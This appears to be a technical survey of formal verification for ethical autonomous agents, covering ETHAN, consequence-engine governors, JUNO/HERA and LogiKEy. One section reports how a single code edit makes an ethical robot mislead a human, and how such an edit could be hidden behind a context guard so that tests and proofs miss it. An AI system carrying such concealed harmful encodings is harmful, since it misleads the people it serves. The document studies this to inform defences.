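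An ETHAN agent controls an unmanned aircraft. Its ordinary plans follow the Rules of the Air, the aviation equivalent of traffic law, and the group assumes that these plans are ethical. Ethical reasoning begins only when no ordinary plan applies or when the agent's plans have failed. The agent then requests new plans from a separate planner, which labels each one with the ethical concerns it might violate. In the prototype, the planner was a set of fixed answers written for each scenario.

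Each concern has a rank, and a higher rank means a more serious violation. The concerns and ranks depend on the phase of flight. For example, moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but harm nobody when it is in the air.

Let *n*<sub>k</sub>(*p*) be the number of concerns of rank *k* that plan *p* violates. Plan *p* is more ethical than plan *q* if there is some rank *i* for which

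*n*<sub>i</sub>(*p*) < *n*<sub>i</sub>(*q*), and *n*<sub>k</sub>(*p*) = *n*<sub>k</sub>(*q*) for every *k* > *i*.

The agent compares the plans at the most serious rank first and works down until the numbers differ. If they never differ, the plans are equally ethical. The 2013 paper splits this condition into two clauses, and a misprint in the first compares the second plan's concerns with themselves.

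In the scenario the group verified, an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the other aircraft keeps coming. The agent has no other ordinary plan, and the planner offers three new ones.

| Order | Plan | Concerns it might violate (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | turn left | turn right to avoid a collision (2) |
| 2 | return to base | do not collide with aircraft (4) |
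| 3 | emergency landing | do not collide with aircraft (4); do not collide with objects on the ground (3); stay above 500 feet (2) |

Turning left comes first because it violates nothing above rank 2. The other two plans tie at rank 4, so they are compared at rank 3, where landing does worse. The aircraft turns left, the intruder copies the move, and the aircraft then escapes by returning to base.

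Under this rule, no number of lower-ranked violations can outweigh a higher-ranked one. In another scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel. Landing in a field with power lines would violate four concerns, the most serious of which has rank 4. Landing in a field with people would violate only two, but one of them has rank 5. The agent therefore prefers the field with power lines, and it prefers an empty public road to either. The rule also doesn't account for how badly a plan violates a concern, so a slight risk of hitting somebody counts as much as a near certainty of doing so.

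*Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023), a talk given ten years later, describes a slightly different rule. When two plans' worst violations are equally grave, the agent prefers the plan with fewer violations in total. Suppose plan A violates one concern of rank 4 and two of rank 1, while plan B violates a different concern of rank 4 and one of rank 3. The agent would choose A under the 2013 rule and B under the 2023 version. A developer has to decide which rule the agent should follow before trying to prove that it does.

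### What the ETHAN proofs establish

For the intruder scenario, AJPF explored every case of the intruder appearing or disappearing and of each plan succeeding or failing. The group proved four properties, in which φ1 is the turn-right rule, φ2 the 500-foot rule, φ3 the ban on hitting objects on the ground and φ4 the ban on hitting aircraft.

```
□(B concern(φ1) → B others_violate([φ1, φ2, φ3, φ4]))
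□(B concern(φ2) → B others_violate([φ2, φ3, φ4]))
□(B concern(φ3) → B others_violate([φ3, φ4]))
□(B concern(φ4) → B others_violate([φ4]))
```

The belief `concern(φ)` means that the chosen plan violates φ, and `others_violate(L)` means that every untried plan violates at least one concern in the list L. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

Together, these properties rule out an agent that violates a grave concern while it still has an untried plan with only lesser violations, but they don't check the whole ranking. For example, a faulty agent could make an emergency landing after the left turn fails, even though it could have returned to base, and still satisfy all four properties, because returning to base also violates φ4. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always takes the most ethical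 option.

The group also ran a search in which the plans were anonymous and AJPF tried every combination of violated concerns. In another search, the group kept the plans and their consequences fixed, varied which plans were available, and checked that the aircraft landed on a road only if it had no field to land in.

None of these proofs can show that the ranks are right, as the first scenario in the 2013 paper illustrates. An aircraft's brakes fail on a runway, and it can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue towards a manned aircraft. The paper's text ranks a collision with the manned aircraft as gravest, and the agent turns left. The printed program reverses the four ranks, making damage to the agent's own aircraft the gravest. Under the ranking rule, an agent with those ranks would continue towards the manned aircraft. The reversal is probably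 a printing error, but a proof that the agent obeys its ranks would succeed for either version.

Having the people affected approve the ranks may not solve this. Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue that collecting stakeholders' values doesn't guarantee that a system is correct, and that dilemmas with no agreed solution make it hard to say what a developer should prove. To supplement the proof that an agent picks the least bad option, Dennis recommends proving sanity checks, such as an overriding safety rule or a legal constraint, and testing whether the agent makes the expected choice in particular cases. A check that the aircraft never continues towards a manned aircraft while it can turn left would expose the reversed ranks, because the check doesn't depend on the ranks.

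### A governor that simulates each action first

ETHAN needs a planner with information about the harms each plan might cause. A consequence engine instead predicts harms by simulating each action before the robot takes it. The engine is part of an ethical governor, an enforcer that screens the actions a robot is considering.

The roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues first tried this on e-pucks, small, simple robots. One e-puck headed for a target while others, standing in for humans, moved towards a hole. The first e-puck could save a "human" by getting in its way, because all the e-pucks were programmed to avoid collisions. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, report that when there was only one human, the robot saved it every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

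The e-puck chose actions by adding weighted scores for progress and danger. For the 2015 version, the group replaced this weighted sum with a strict order of priority. Winfield's suggested scale scores a safe outcome 0, a collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10. The engine first adds up each action's scores for humans and keeps only the actions with the lowest total. It then does the same with the robot's scores for the remaining actions. The robot then picks whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal. If driving on would let a human fall (10) and intervening would cause a collision (4), only intervening remains after the first step.

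The group checked this engine in two ways. They first put it in a simulated robot on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle, and proved that the robot always reached its target. They couldn't prove that humans never fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human. But they did prove that if the robot believed that a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to that person, it never came to believe that the human had fallen in.

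They also exported the model to PRISM, a checker that calculates probabilities. PRISM calculated that the first human never fell in and the second fell in 71.9% of the time. These figures are a poor guide to the real e-pucks, because the simulated robot could cross the grid in one step and always began by moving to the same far corner, which left the second human out of reach.

For the second check, they removed the grid and tested the engine alone. They used AJPF to give it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four predicted outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision and the robot in a collision. That allows 16 sets of outcomes per action and 65,536 combinations in all. They proved that the engine selects an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if the other three actions are also predicted to do so. This proof is more useful to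 a developer than the first, because it doesn't depend on where the hole is or how the robot moves.

Because the order is strict, the engine can't let the robot come slightly too close to a person to avoid its own destruction. The engine also looks only one action ahead, so it may lead the robot into a position where every further action is harmful.

### The governor on walking robots

A governor that only screens actions can't rescue anyone unless the robot's controller happens to propose a rescue. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, added a planner in 2019. Their ethical layer works in these steps:

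1. A simulator predicts the result of each task that the robot's controller suggests.
2. If every task leaves the human too close to danger, the planner proposes three points where the robot could intercept the human, and the simulator tests those too.
3. A decision module compares all the results and sends the best task to the robot.
4. A log, called the ethical black box, records the beliefs, rules and comparisons behind the choice.

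Bremner and colleagues used Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics as the rules, which require a robot to protect humans, obey them and protect itself, in that order. They don't consider these laws adequate, but chose them because they are simple and well known. The robot ignores differences between tasks that are all good enough under a law. If two tasks both keep the human at a safe distance, for example, it moves on to the second law.

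The experiments used two NAO humanoid robots, one playing the human, in an arena with a dangerous object and a safe one.

| Experiment | Human | Robot's initial objective | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | stands still | dangerous object, its own goal | went to the safe object |
| Obedience | stands still | dangerous object, by order | went to the dangerous object |
| Rescue | walks towards danger | safe object, its own goal | stopped the human, then went to the safe object |
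| Rescue against orders | walks towards danger | dangerous object, by order | stopped the human, then obeyed |
| Rescue with an extra rule | walks towards danger | safe object, its own goal | stopped the human at a point that allowed more waiting time |

Each row reports a single trial, which Bremner and colleagues describe as representative of several. In the first rescue, the simulator estimated walking times inaccurately, and the robot reached the human from the side instead of meeting it at the planned point. The rescue still worked because the layer re-evaluated its choice about once a second. With the extra rule, which favoured points where the robot would arrive well before the human, the interception was cleaner but much closer to the danger.

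Bremner and colleagues then checked the decision module for cases in which the human has given an order. They proved one property for each law, stated here for a chosen task and any alternative:

- The chosen task either keeps the human out of significant danger or puts them in less danger than the alternative.
- If the chosen task leaves the robot further from its ordered objective, the alternative puts the human in more danger.
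- If the chosen task puts the robot in more danger, the alternative is worse for the human or for the order.

In this case, AJPF checked a translation of the robot's program rather than the program itself, because AJPF runs only Java and the decision module uses BDIPython, a library the team wrote so that roboticists could program BDI agents in Python. A translator automatically converts the agent's rules into AIL structures that AJPF can check. For full assurance, Bremner and colleagues recommend building a checker that runs Python directly.

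### How one more option turned seconds into days

The proofs about the decision module show how quickly state explosion sets in.

| Tasks to choose from | Results the comparisons could return | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | any | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| 3 | any | unknown | stopped after a week |
| 3 | only consistent ones | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

The cause is the number of comparisons. With two tasks, the module compares one pair on danger to the human, distance from the objective and danger to the robot, and each comparison can favour either task or neither. It can also compare the pair on walking distance and waiting time, without ties. Whether the human is already close to danger adds a factor of two, giving up to 2 × 3³ × 2² = 216 combinations. Three tasks form three pairs, so the limit rises to 2 × (3³ × 2²)³, or about 2.5 million.

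Many of these combinations make no sense. For example, the checker can generate one in which task 1 is safer than task 2, task 2 is safer than task 3, and task 3 is safer than task 1. The module then selects no task because none is best, so an attempt to prove that it always selects one failed quickly. Bremner and colleagues excluded these circular rankings, and AJPF then completed the proofs. The proofs therefore assume that the rest of the robot never produces such rankings, which Bremner and colleagues argue informally is true. A run-time monitor like the one Ferrando and colleagues built for cruise control could check for violations of this assumption.

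Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks enough because the planner adds three interception points. However, the robot in the rescue experiments chose from five options, the three points and the two objects, so the proofs don't directly cover the choice it made in its rescues. Five tasks form ten pairs and allow about 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> combinations without the assumption, far more than AJPF could search. A mathematical proof about the comparison rule for any number of tasks would close this gap better than a longer search.

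AJPF is also slow to process each state. In 2011, Dennis and colleagues compared it with earlier work on two robots that collect and burn rubbish. In that work, Spin, a widely used model checker, had explored 333,413 states in 65 seconds, or about 5,000 a second, using a version of the program translated into Spin's own language. AJPF took nine hours to explore 23,655 states for the same property, or fewer than one a second, because every step of the agent requires many low-level Java instructions. The comparison is rough, since the underlying software had changed between the two studies.

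The number of states also grew exponentially when the group added agents to simulated auctions and contract negotiations. Their main solution is to check small parts separately. A developer can prove properties of each agent alone and then combine the results by deduction. The ethical layer is a separate component, so AJPF can also check it without the rest of the robot.

### Right reasons and wrong facts

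All these proofs concern the choice an agent makes, given its beliefs. If a sensor misses a person, or the simulator predicts the wrong path, the robot may do harm even though every proved property still holds. Fisher (2015) said in a talk that verifying the agent covers what the system tries to do and why, but not what it does.

The group accepts this division partly because an exhaustive proof about a robot and its whole environment is impossible. Any attempt would bury assumptions about the world in a model, where users might never see them. Engineers also have established methods for checking control systems, which manned vehicles use too. The new part is the agent that replaces the pilot or driver, so the check is whether it decides as a competent human would with the same information.

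A developer can still connect the agent's choices to the world by adding explicit assumptions. Suppose AJPF proves that a vehicle always brakes when it believes there is an obstacle ahead. If the sensors detect every obstacle within 50 metres, and the vehicle stops within 40 metres, including the distance it travels while reacting, it will not hit a stationary obstacle. AJPF proves only the first claim. The engineers responsible for the sensors and brakes have to justify the other two, which specify exactly what they need to establish.

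This reasoning works better for ETHAN's aircraft than for the rescue robot, because brakes and flight controls have a long record of testing and a simulator of human behaviour does not. In Bremner and colleagues' simulator, people walk in a straight line towards an object and don't know which objects are dangerous. The robot that played the human behaved the same way, so the experiments never tested what happens when a person turns round, or knows about the danger and has a reason to approach it.

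### What a developer can use in 2026

The MCAPL Project's public repository contains AIL, AJPF, Gwendolen, GOAL and a variant of Gwendolen for autonomous space systems. For ethical agents, it also includes an ethical version of Gwendolen, a declarative ethical governor, the verification tools for BDIPython, and Juno, a system that accounts for changing contexts. *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024) covers installation and how to use AIL and AJPF. The repository lists no component for agents driven by language models.

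A developer using these tools still has to supply the ranks or priorities, the list of perceptions, and a planner or simulator that identifies possible harms. Dennis counts some of this work among the field's open problems, including writing down ethical knowledge and getting an agent the information it needs to begin ethical reasoning. She also lists reasoning about sequences of actions and about several agents at once, which would enlarge AJPF's search, already hard to complete.

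## JUNO: changing the ethical theory and the context without losing the proof

ETHAN's ranking of ethical concerns depends on the phase of flight, but its developers assumed that something outside the agent would supply the right ranking at the right time. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues (2021) moved this step into the agent in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*. Their system, JUNO, detects changes in its circumstances and adjusts its ethical encoding, which is the set of utilities, duties or rules it uses to represent right and wrong. It can also work with more than one ethical theory, because a separate component called HERA does the moral reasoning. AJPF, MCAPL's model checker, can check the agent's decisions under every combination of circumstances.

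### HERA: one description, several theories

HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) is a Python library that keeps the description of a situation separate from the ethical theory used to judge it, so a developer can change the theory without describing the situation again. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) argues that more people are likely to accept an action if it is permissible under several theories, and that a robot can hesitate and ask a human when its theories conflict.

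The description is a model with these parts, illustrated here with a smart home:

| Part | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | actions, of which the agent takes one | turn on the lights; evacuate |
| B | background facts | it is day; there is a fire |
| C | consequences | people can see |
| F | a causal mechanism for each consequence | `people_can_see := day ∨ lights_on` |
| u | utilities | u(safe) = 50 |
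| P | the people affected | residents |
| K | whether something affects a person well (+) or badly (−) | K(safe, residents) = + |
| G | the goals of each action | evacuating has the goal `safe` |

An option *w* is one action together with the background facts. HERA applies the mechanisms to work out every consequence of that option. Each consequence is either true or false, so HERA can't represent an action with a 70% chance of success.

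HERA also has to identify causes. It counts *x* as a cause of *y*, written *x* ⇝ *y*, if both happened and *y* would not have happened without *x*. This test misses some harms. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) gives the example of an agent who shoots someone already dying of poison. The victim would have died anyway, so the shot doesn't count as a cause of death.

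The utilitarian test adds up the utilities of an option's consequences. It permits *w* if no alternative has a higher total:

Σ u(c) for all c true in *w* ≥ Σ u(c) for all c true in *w*′, for every option *w*′.

The Kantian test formalises Immanuel Kant's rule that one must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. For an action *a* and a person *p*:

- `means(p)`: *a* causes something that affects *p*, well or badly, and that in turn causes one of the action's goals.
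- `end(p)`: one of the action's goals affects *p* well.
- *a* is permissible if `means(p) → end(p)` for every *p*.

This is the JUNO paper's short version of the definition of `end(p)`. Lindner and Bentzen's original also requires that none of the action's goals affects *p* badly. Without that clause, an action intended to seriously harm a person could pass if it also gave them a small benefit, so a developer should check which definition the software uses.

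The tests can disagree even when an action harms nobody. In another of Lindner and Bentzen's examples, Bob gives Alice flowers because her delight will please Celia. Everyone gains, so the utilitarian test permits the gift. The Kantian test forbids it because Alice's happiness is a means to Bob's goal but not itself one of his goals.

The verdicts of a formalised ethical theory can't be reliably predicted from its name. Lindner and colleagues describe a care robot that gets an elderly man to exercise by falsely telling him that it will go to the junkyard unless he does. His false belief has a utility of −1, good health +5 and poor health −5, so lying is better under the utilitarian test, with a total of 4 against −5 for not lying. The principle of double effect accepts harm as a side effect but never as a means, and it forbids the lie because the false belief is what gets him to exercise.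 Lindner and colleagues did not apply the Kantian test to this case, but its definitions would permit the lie because the man benefits from the robot's goal, even though Kant himself condemned lying.

Lindner and Bentzen say they are reconstructing Kant's central ideas, not seeking a correct interpretation of him. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) objects on more practical grounds that the test rests on an informal and subjective notion of "affect". Someone has to fill in K by deciding what is good or bad for each person, and a single entry can change the verdict.

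### Guards and updates

JUNO represents each context as a pair ⟨φ, f⟩. The guard φ is a logical formula that is true when the agent is in that context, and the update function f changes the ethical encoding to suit the context. Dennis and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that saves energy by switching off lights. Every ten minutes, it calculates the total utility of having the lights off and switches them off if the total is above zero.

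| Context | u(lights off) | u(poor visibility) | Would people be in the dark? | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | +1 | −10 | no | 1 | switch off |
| Evening | +1 | −10 | yes | 1 − 10 = −9 | leave on |
| Night | +1 | 0 | yes | 1 + 0 = 1 | switch off |

Day and evening have the same utilities, and the decision differs only because daylight makes the lamps unnecessary. At night the utilities change, on the assumption that people who are asleep don't need to see. Someone reading at one in the morning would therefore have no light. The larger smart-home example avoids this with the guard `night ∧ awake`, under which people benefit from being able to see.

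The full JUNO agent repeats this cycle:

1. It reads its sensors, updates its beliefs and draws further conclusions from them.
2. It returns to a default model and applies the update of every context whose guard is true.
3. It builds a HERA model from the result and asks HERA which actions are permissible.
4. It picks one of those actions and carries it out, or does nothing if HERA permits none.
5. It removes beliefs that the action has made obsolete, such as a duty it has now fulfilled.

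Updates can change utilities and effects on people, but can only add goals and background facts. Returning to the default model in step 2 therefore prevents a goal from outlasting its context. The default model should contain as little as possible, because no context can remove a goal or fact from it.

Several guards can be true at once, for example when a fire starts at night. JUNO then applies all the updates one after another. To make sure that their order doesn't matter, Dennis and colleagues impose a consistency condition. If φ and φ′ can be true together, their updates must agree wherever they overlap:

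- u<sub>φ</sub>(c) = u<sub>φ′</sub>(c) for every consequence c whose utility both change
- K<sub>φ</sub>(v, p) = K<sub>φ′</sub>(v, p) for every effect on a person that both change

In the lights example, evening sets the utility of poor visibility to −10 and night sets it to 0, so the two contexts are consistent only if they can never overlap. Because `evening` and `night` are just names in a logic program, the developer has to state that they exclude each other or write the second guard as `night ∧ ¬evening`.

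The condition doesn't cover goals. A burglary context could add the goal "doors locked" and a fire context the goal "doors open", and the two contexts would still meet the condition. The agent would then have both goals if a burglar started a fire.

### The games console

The smart home in the case study can turn on the lights, turn on a games console or evacuate the house. The console keeps the children quiet, which helps a parent who wants to watch television or wrap Christmas presents.

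With the utilitarian test, the agent does nothing on an ordinary day, turns on the lights in the evening, and evacuates if there is a fire. If the children are noisy, it turns on the console for either kind of parent.

With the Kantian test, the agent turns on the console only for the parent who is wrapping presents. Whether the parent wants to wrap presents or watch television, the console affects the children by making them quiet, and their quiet serves the parent's goal, so the children are a means. The presents benefit the children, so in that case the children are also an end. The parent's television doesn't benefit them, so the test forbids turning on the console even in the evening, when the children are allowed screen time. This verdict depends on one entry in K, which Dennis and colleagues admit is debatable. If a rested parent is good for the children, the television case passes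 too.

JUNO also assigns goals differently. HERA requires users to list the goals of each action, which they found difficult. In JUNO, users list goals for the whole system, and an action's goals are those on the list that it causes. This is easier, but it loses the distinction in the flower example. If the happiness of both Alice and Celia is on the list, giving the flowers has both as goals, whatever the reason for giving them.

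An earlier version of the case had three possible actions and treated video games as bad for the child. Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems*, found that each of three theories chose a different one:

| Theory | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | turn on the game | the mother watches television, which has a higher utility than wrapping |
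| Kantian | turn on the game and remind the mother about the presents | wrapping benefits the child |
| Double effect | do nothing | both other choices use a harm to achieve a good |

The Kantian test can only rule out actions. On a quiet evening it permits everything, so an agent with no other rule would be as likely to evacuate the house as to turn on the lights. Dennis and colleagues therefore use the utilitarian test to choose among the permitted actions. Lindner and Bentzen had suggested a rule closer to Kant, under which the agent chooses a permitted action whose goals benefit the most people.

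### What the fire proof leaves open

Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to prove one safety requirement for both versions of the agent:

`□(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate))`

In words, whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts to evacuate the house. AJPF tried the contexts in every combination and order, as it does with perceptions. The Kantian result depends on the second rule, because an agent that chose freely among permitted actions could keep turning on the lights during a fire.

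The property requires nothing until the agent *believes* there is a fire. A house without a smoke detector would satisfy it, and so would one that reads its sensors too rarely.

The property requires the attempt only "eventually", so, like other liveness properties, it sets no deadline. An agent that turned on the console, waited an hour and then raised the alarm would comply. A developer could instead require the attempt to come before any other action.

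The property concerns whether the agent attempts an evacuation. In a later model of the house, the residents leave only if the agent attempts one and they can see, so an alarm in a dark house would satisfy the property even if everyone stayed inside.

The proof also covers only the theories and encodings that AJPF checked. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a JUNO smart home that used the principle of double effect. To evacuate people at night, the house had to turn on the lights. The developers had given `lights_on` a utility of −1 because it used electricity, and people's safety a utility of 10. Having the lights on therefore counted as a harm. The principle forbids using a harm as a means to a good consequence, however small the harm, so the house did not evacuate people.

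Each entry in that model looks reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved the model without noticing the problem. The JUNO team couldn't agree on a solution at first. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards making electricity use a separate result of the lights being on, since using electricity doesn't help people escape.

That change may not be enough for the simplified model in the paper. Double effect also requires an action to have an intended consequence with positive utility. The only intended consequence of evacuating is that people leave the house, and the model assigns a utility to their being safe but not to their leaving. If the missing value is zero, the test would forbid evacuation even in daylight. Developers who change a theory or repair a model need to run the proof again.

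They should also reconsider what the agent does when HERA permits no action. JUNO guarantees that HERA has approved every action the agent takes except doing nothing, which it never submits to HERA. Doing nothing may be the worst choice in a fire.

### Editing an agent towards harm

JUNO's developers expect users to edit the encoding, for example after changing their minds about screen time. Someone could also edit it to cause harm, and *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) showed that a small edit can be enough.

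They used two NAO robots, one playing a human, in an arena with two buttons. Pressing one button earned a reward, and pressing the other incurred a penalty. Only the assistant robot knew which was which. About once a second, it predicted the results of five actions: going to either button, pointing to either button or doing nothing. It scored the final position of each robot with the formula

q = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(d − 0.25)</sup>),

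where *d* is the distance in metres from the wrong button. A robot that ends up at the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one that ends up a metre away scores almost 1. A single line of code then determined whose score counted.

| Version | Score it maximises | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | the human's | pointed to the right button when the human headed for the wrong one |
| Competitive | its own | went to the right button itself |
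| Aggressive | minus the human's | pointed to the wrong button when the human headed for the right one |

The experiment was small, and the "human" followed every hint because Vanderelst and Winfield had programmed it to. Real people might stop trusting a robot that misled them. The result still supports Vanderelst and Winfield's main point, that a robot needs the same predictions to help someone as to harm them. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Nallur (2020) similarly calls a robot's ethics "extremely fragile" when it depends on programmed utility functions.

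In JUNO, the equivalent edit would change u(safe) from 50 to −50. A guard could limit the change to certain hours or visitors, making it hard to find by testing. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their method could produce unethical behaviour that depends on context. They reply that transparent encodings make it harder to develop and deploy deliberately unethical systems, though they don't claim that transparency prevents misuse.

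They offer no experiment to support this, and the line that Vanderelst and Winfield changed was also easy to read. Transparency helps if somebody other than the editor inspects the encoding. Model checking can make that inspection more thorough, because AJPF would search every context and find one in which the house fails to evacuate. AJPF would not detect a harmful edit that breaks none of the stated properties, and a malicious developer could skip the check.

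Vanderelst and Winfield considered making robots confirm their ethical rules with a secure server before operating. They doubted that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and concluded that preventing misuse requires legislation.

### Conflicting theories and uncertain outcomes

JUNO rules out clashing contexts, and Dennis and colleagues left how to handle real conflicts to future work. One possible approach comes from *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022), which defines a moral conflict as a case where no plan satisfies all of an agent's values. The agent then temporarily sets aside as few values as it can so that some plan satisfies the rest. In the burglary and fire example, it might set aside the goal of keeping the doors locked.

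In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) let the context change how much weight each theory gets. In their example, a small firefighting robot can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin that dozens of people may need if a military blockade continues. The robot has little time and computing power, so its forecast about the blockade is unreliable. Szabo and Modgil therefore reduce the weight of the utilitarian judgement about the insulin, but not of the one about the patient.

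This can make the robot reject an option that every theory prefers. Suppose utilitarianism scores the insulin 10 and the patient 8, while a rule-based theory scores them 2 and 1, so both prefer the insulin. If utilitarianism has a weight of 0.1 and the rule-based theory 0.9 for the insulin, but each has 0.5 for the patient, the combined scores are 2.8 and 4.5, and the robot saves the patient. These numbers are only an illustration, but Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can overrule a unanimous preference in this way. They see it as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and do not think it is necessarily a fault. A developer who used such a method would have to explain the agent's choice to users.

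JUNO also assumes that the outcome of each action is known for certain. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025), which Dennis co-wrote, drops this assumption. In its example, Hal has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits two hours for his delivery, he has an 84% chance of dying. If he steals, he and Carla each have a 25% chance of dying. With each death valued at −10, stealing has a higher expected utility (−5) than waiting (−8.4), but it violates a duty not to steal.

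The planner lets the people responsible for the system rank the ethical theories, with ties allowed. For each possible outcome, it then checks whether another action could foreseeably have avoided a moral violation. It prefers the plan least likely to end in such an avoidable violation.

*Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) compares agents that may depart from their assigned tasks on moral grounds. Purely utilitarian agents carried out more rescues but sometimes sacrificed the task. Agents that reasoned only from duties broke no norms but did not take opportunities to rescue anyone.

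Lindner and two colleagues later extended the tests of HERA's principles from single actions to whole plans. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) used that method to explain why one plan is morally acceptable and another is not. A user study in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) found that such explanations can help people understand which principle a robot follows. The explanations could also help users notice a verdict they never intended, such as the refusal to evacuate in the dark.

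Felix Lindner, the first author of the HERA paper, died in April 2023. His Ulm University page, *Jun.-Prof. Dr. Felix Lindner*, lists no publications after 2022. The smart-home models are still available with MCAPL, so a developer can change the theory or the utilities and rerun the fire check.

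## LogiKEy: testing an ethical theory and its logic before an agent uses them

A JUNO developer can replace one ethical theory with another, but the underlying logic stays the same, and it can also be flawed. The standard logic of duties fails when breaching one duty creates another, as when someone who has broken a promise owes an apology. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) introduced LogiKEy, a method and a library of reusable files for finding such failures before an agent depends on the rules.

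### Chisholm's paradox

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. The standard version writes `O p` for "it ought to be that p", which is true if p holds in every ideal world, meaning every world where all duties are fulfilled. Two of its axioms matter here:

- K: `O(p → q) → (O p → O q)`. If "if p then q" ought to hold, and p ought to hold, then q ought to hold.
- D: `¬(O p ∧ O ¬p)`. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

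In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man, Jones, who ought to go and help his neighbours. If Jones goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. The story makes sense, but its usual translation into logic leads to a contradiction. Let g mean that Jones goes and t that he tells them.

| Line | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
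| 1 | `O g` | he ought to go |
| 2 | `O(g → t)` | it ought to be that if he goes, he tells them |
| 3 | `¬g → O ¬t` | if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them |
| 4 | `¬g` | he doesn't go |
| 5 | `O g → O t` | line 2 and axiom K |
| 6 | `O t` | lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | `O ¬t` | lines 3 and 4 |
| 8 | `¬(O t ∧ O ¬t)` | axiom D, which contradicts lines 6 and 7 |

Line 6 describes the ideal worlds, in which Jones goes. Line 7 is about what he should do now that he is staying at home. Standard deontic logic has only one "ought" to express both.

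Moving the O doesn't solve the problem. In each of the two conditional duties, the O can go before the whole conditional or only before its second half, which gives four translations. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) reports what automatic tools found for each.

| Duty if he goes | Duty if he stays | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `O(g → t)` | `¬g → O ¬t` | contradiction |
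| `O(g → t)` | `O(¬g → ¬t)` | the duty if he stays follows from `O g` |
| `g → O t` | `¬g → O ¬t` | the duty if he goes follows from `¬g` |
| `g → O t` | `O(¬g → ¬t)` | both of these redundancies |

The redundancies are faults because the original sentences are independent of each other. In the second translation, `O g` also implies `O(¬g → t)`, so the same duty to go produces opposite instructions for someone who stays at home.

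### An agent with the paradox built in

Suppose a developer gives the travelling agent three rules, with b for buying a ticket and c for paying the conductor. The agent ought to buy a ticket (`O b`). It ought to be that if the agent buys a ticket, it doesn't pay the conductor (`O(b → ¬c)`). If the agent hasn't bought a ticket, it ought to pay the conductor (`¬b → O c`).

The rules work as long as the agent has a ticket. If the ticket machine is broken and the agent boards without one, the rules imply both `O c` and `O ¬c`. Everything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so every action becomes both obligatory and forbidden. A filter that blocks forbidden actions would then block even paying the conductor, and one that approves obligatory actions would approve even pulling the emergency brake.

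Tests in which the agent always has a ticket would not expose this fault. It appears only after the agent has broken a rule.

### Duties that depend on circumstances

Dyadic deontic logics add a conditional duty, `O(q/p)`, meaning that q ought to hold given p. In system E, which the philosopher Lennart Åqvist devised, a relation of betterness compares the possible worlds. `O(q/p)` is true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. The ticket rules fit this ranking:

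| Rank | Ticket bought | Conductor paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | yes |
| 4 | no | no |

The best world overall has a ticket, which gives `O b`. The best world with a ticket has no second payment, which gives `O(¬c/b)`. The best world without a ticket has a payment to the conductor, which gives `O(c/¬b)`. All three duties hold without contradiction.

However, the developer has to word the agent's queries carefully. In system E, the plain duty `O c` still concerns the best world overall, where nobody pays the conductor. The query "ought I to pay?" would therefore return no, even for an agent without a ticket. The query has to include the condition: "ought I to pay, given that I have no ticket?" José Carmo and Andrew Jones devised a different logic that separates ideal duties from those that apply in the actual situation. Benzmüller and colleagues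 expect the search for the most suitable deontic logic to continue for a long time, and they designed LogiKEy so that developers can compare candidates.

### One data-protection case through three layers

LogiKEy has three layers: a logic, an ethical or legal theory written in that logic, and the cases to which the theory applies. All three are encoded in higher-order logic, which is expressive enough to define other logics because it allows general statements about properties and functions as well as objects.

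For the first layer, the developer treats each sentence as a function that returns true or false for each possible world. The symbol λ introduces such a function. The two kinds of duty then become short definitions:

- Standard logic: `O φ := λw. ∀v. (R w v → φ v)`. Here `R w v` means that v is an ideal world as seen from w.
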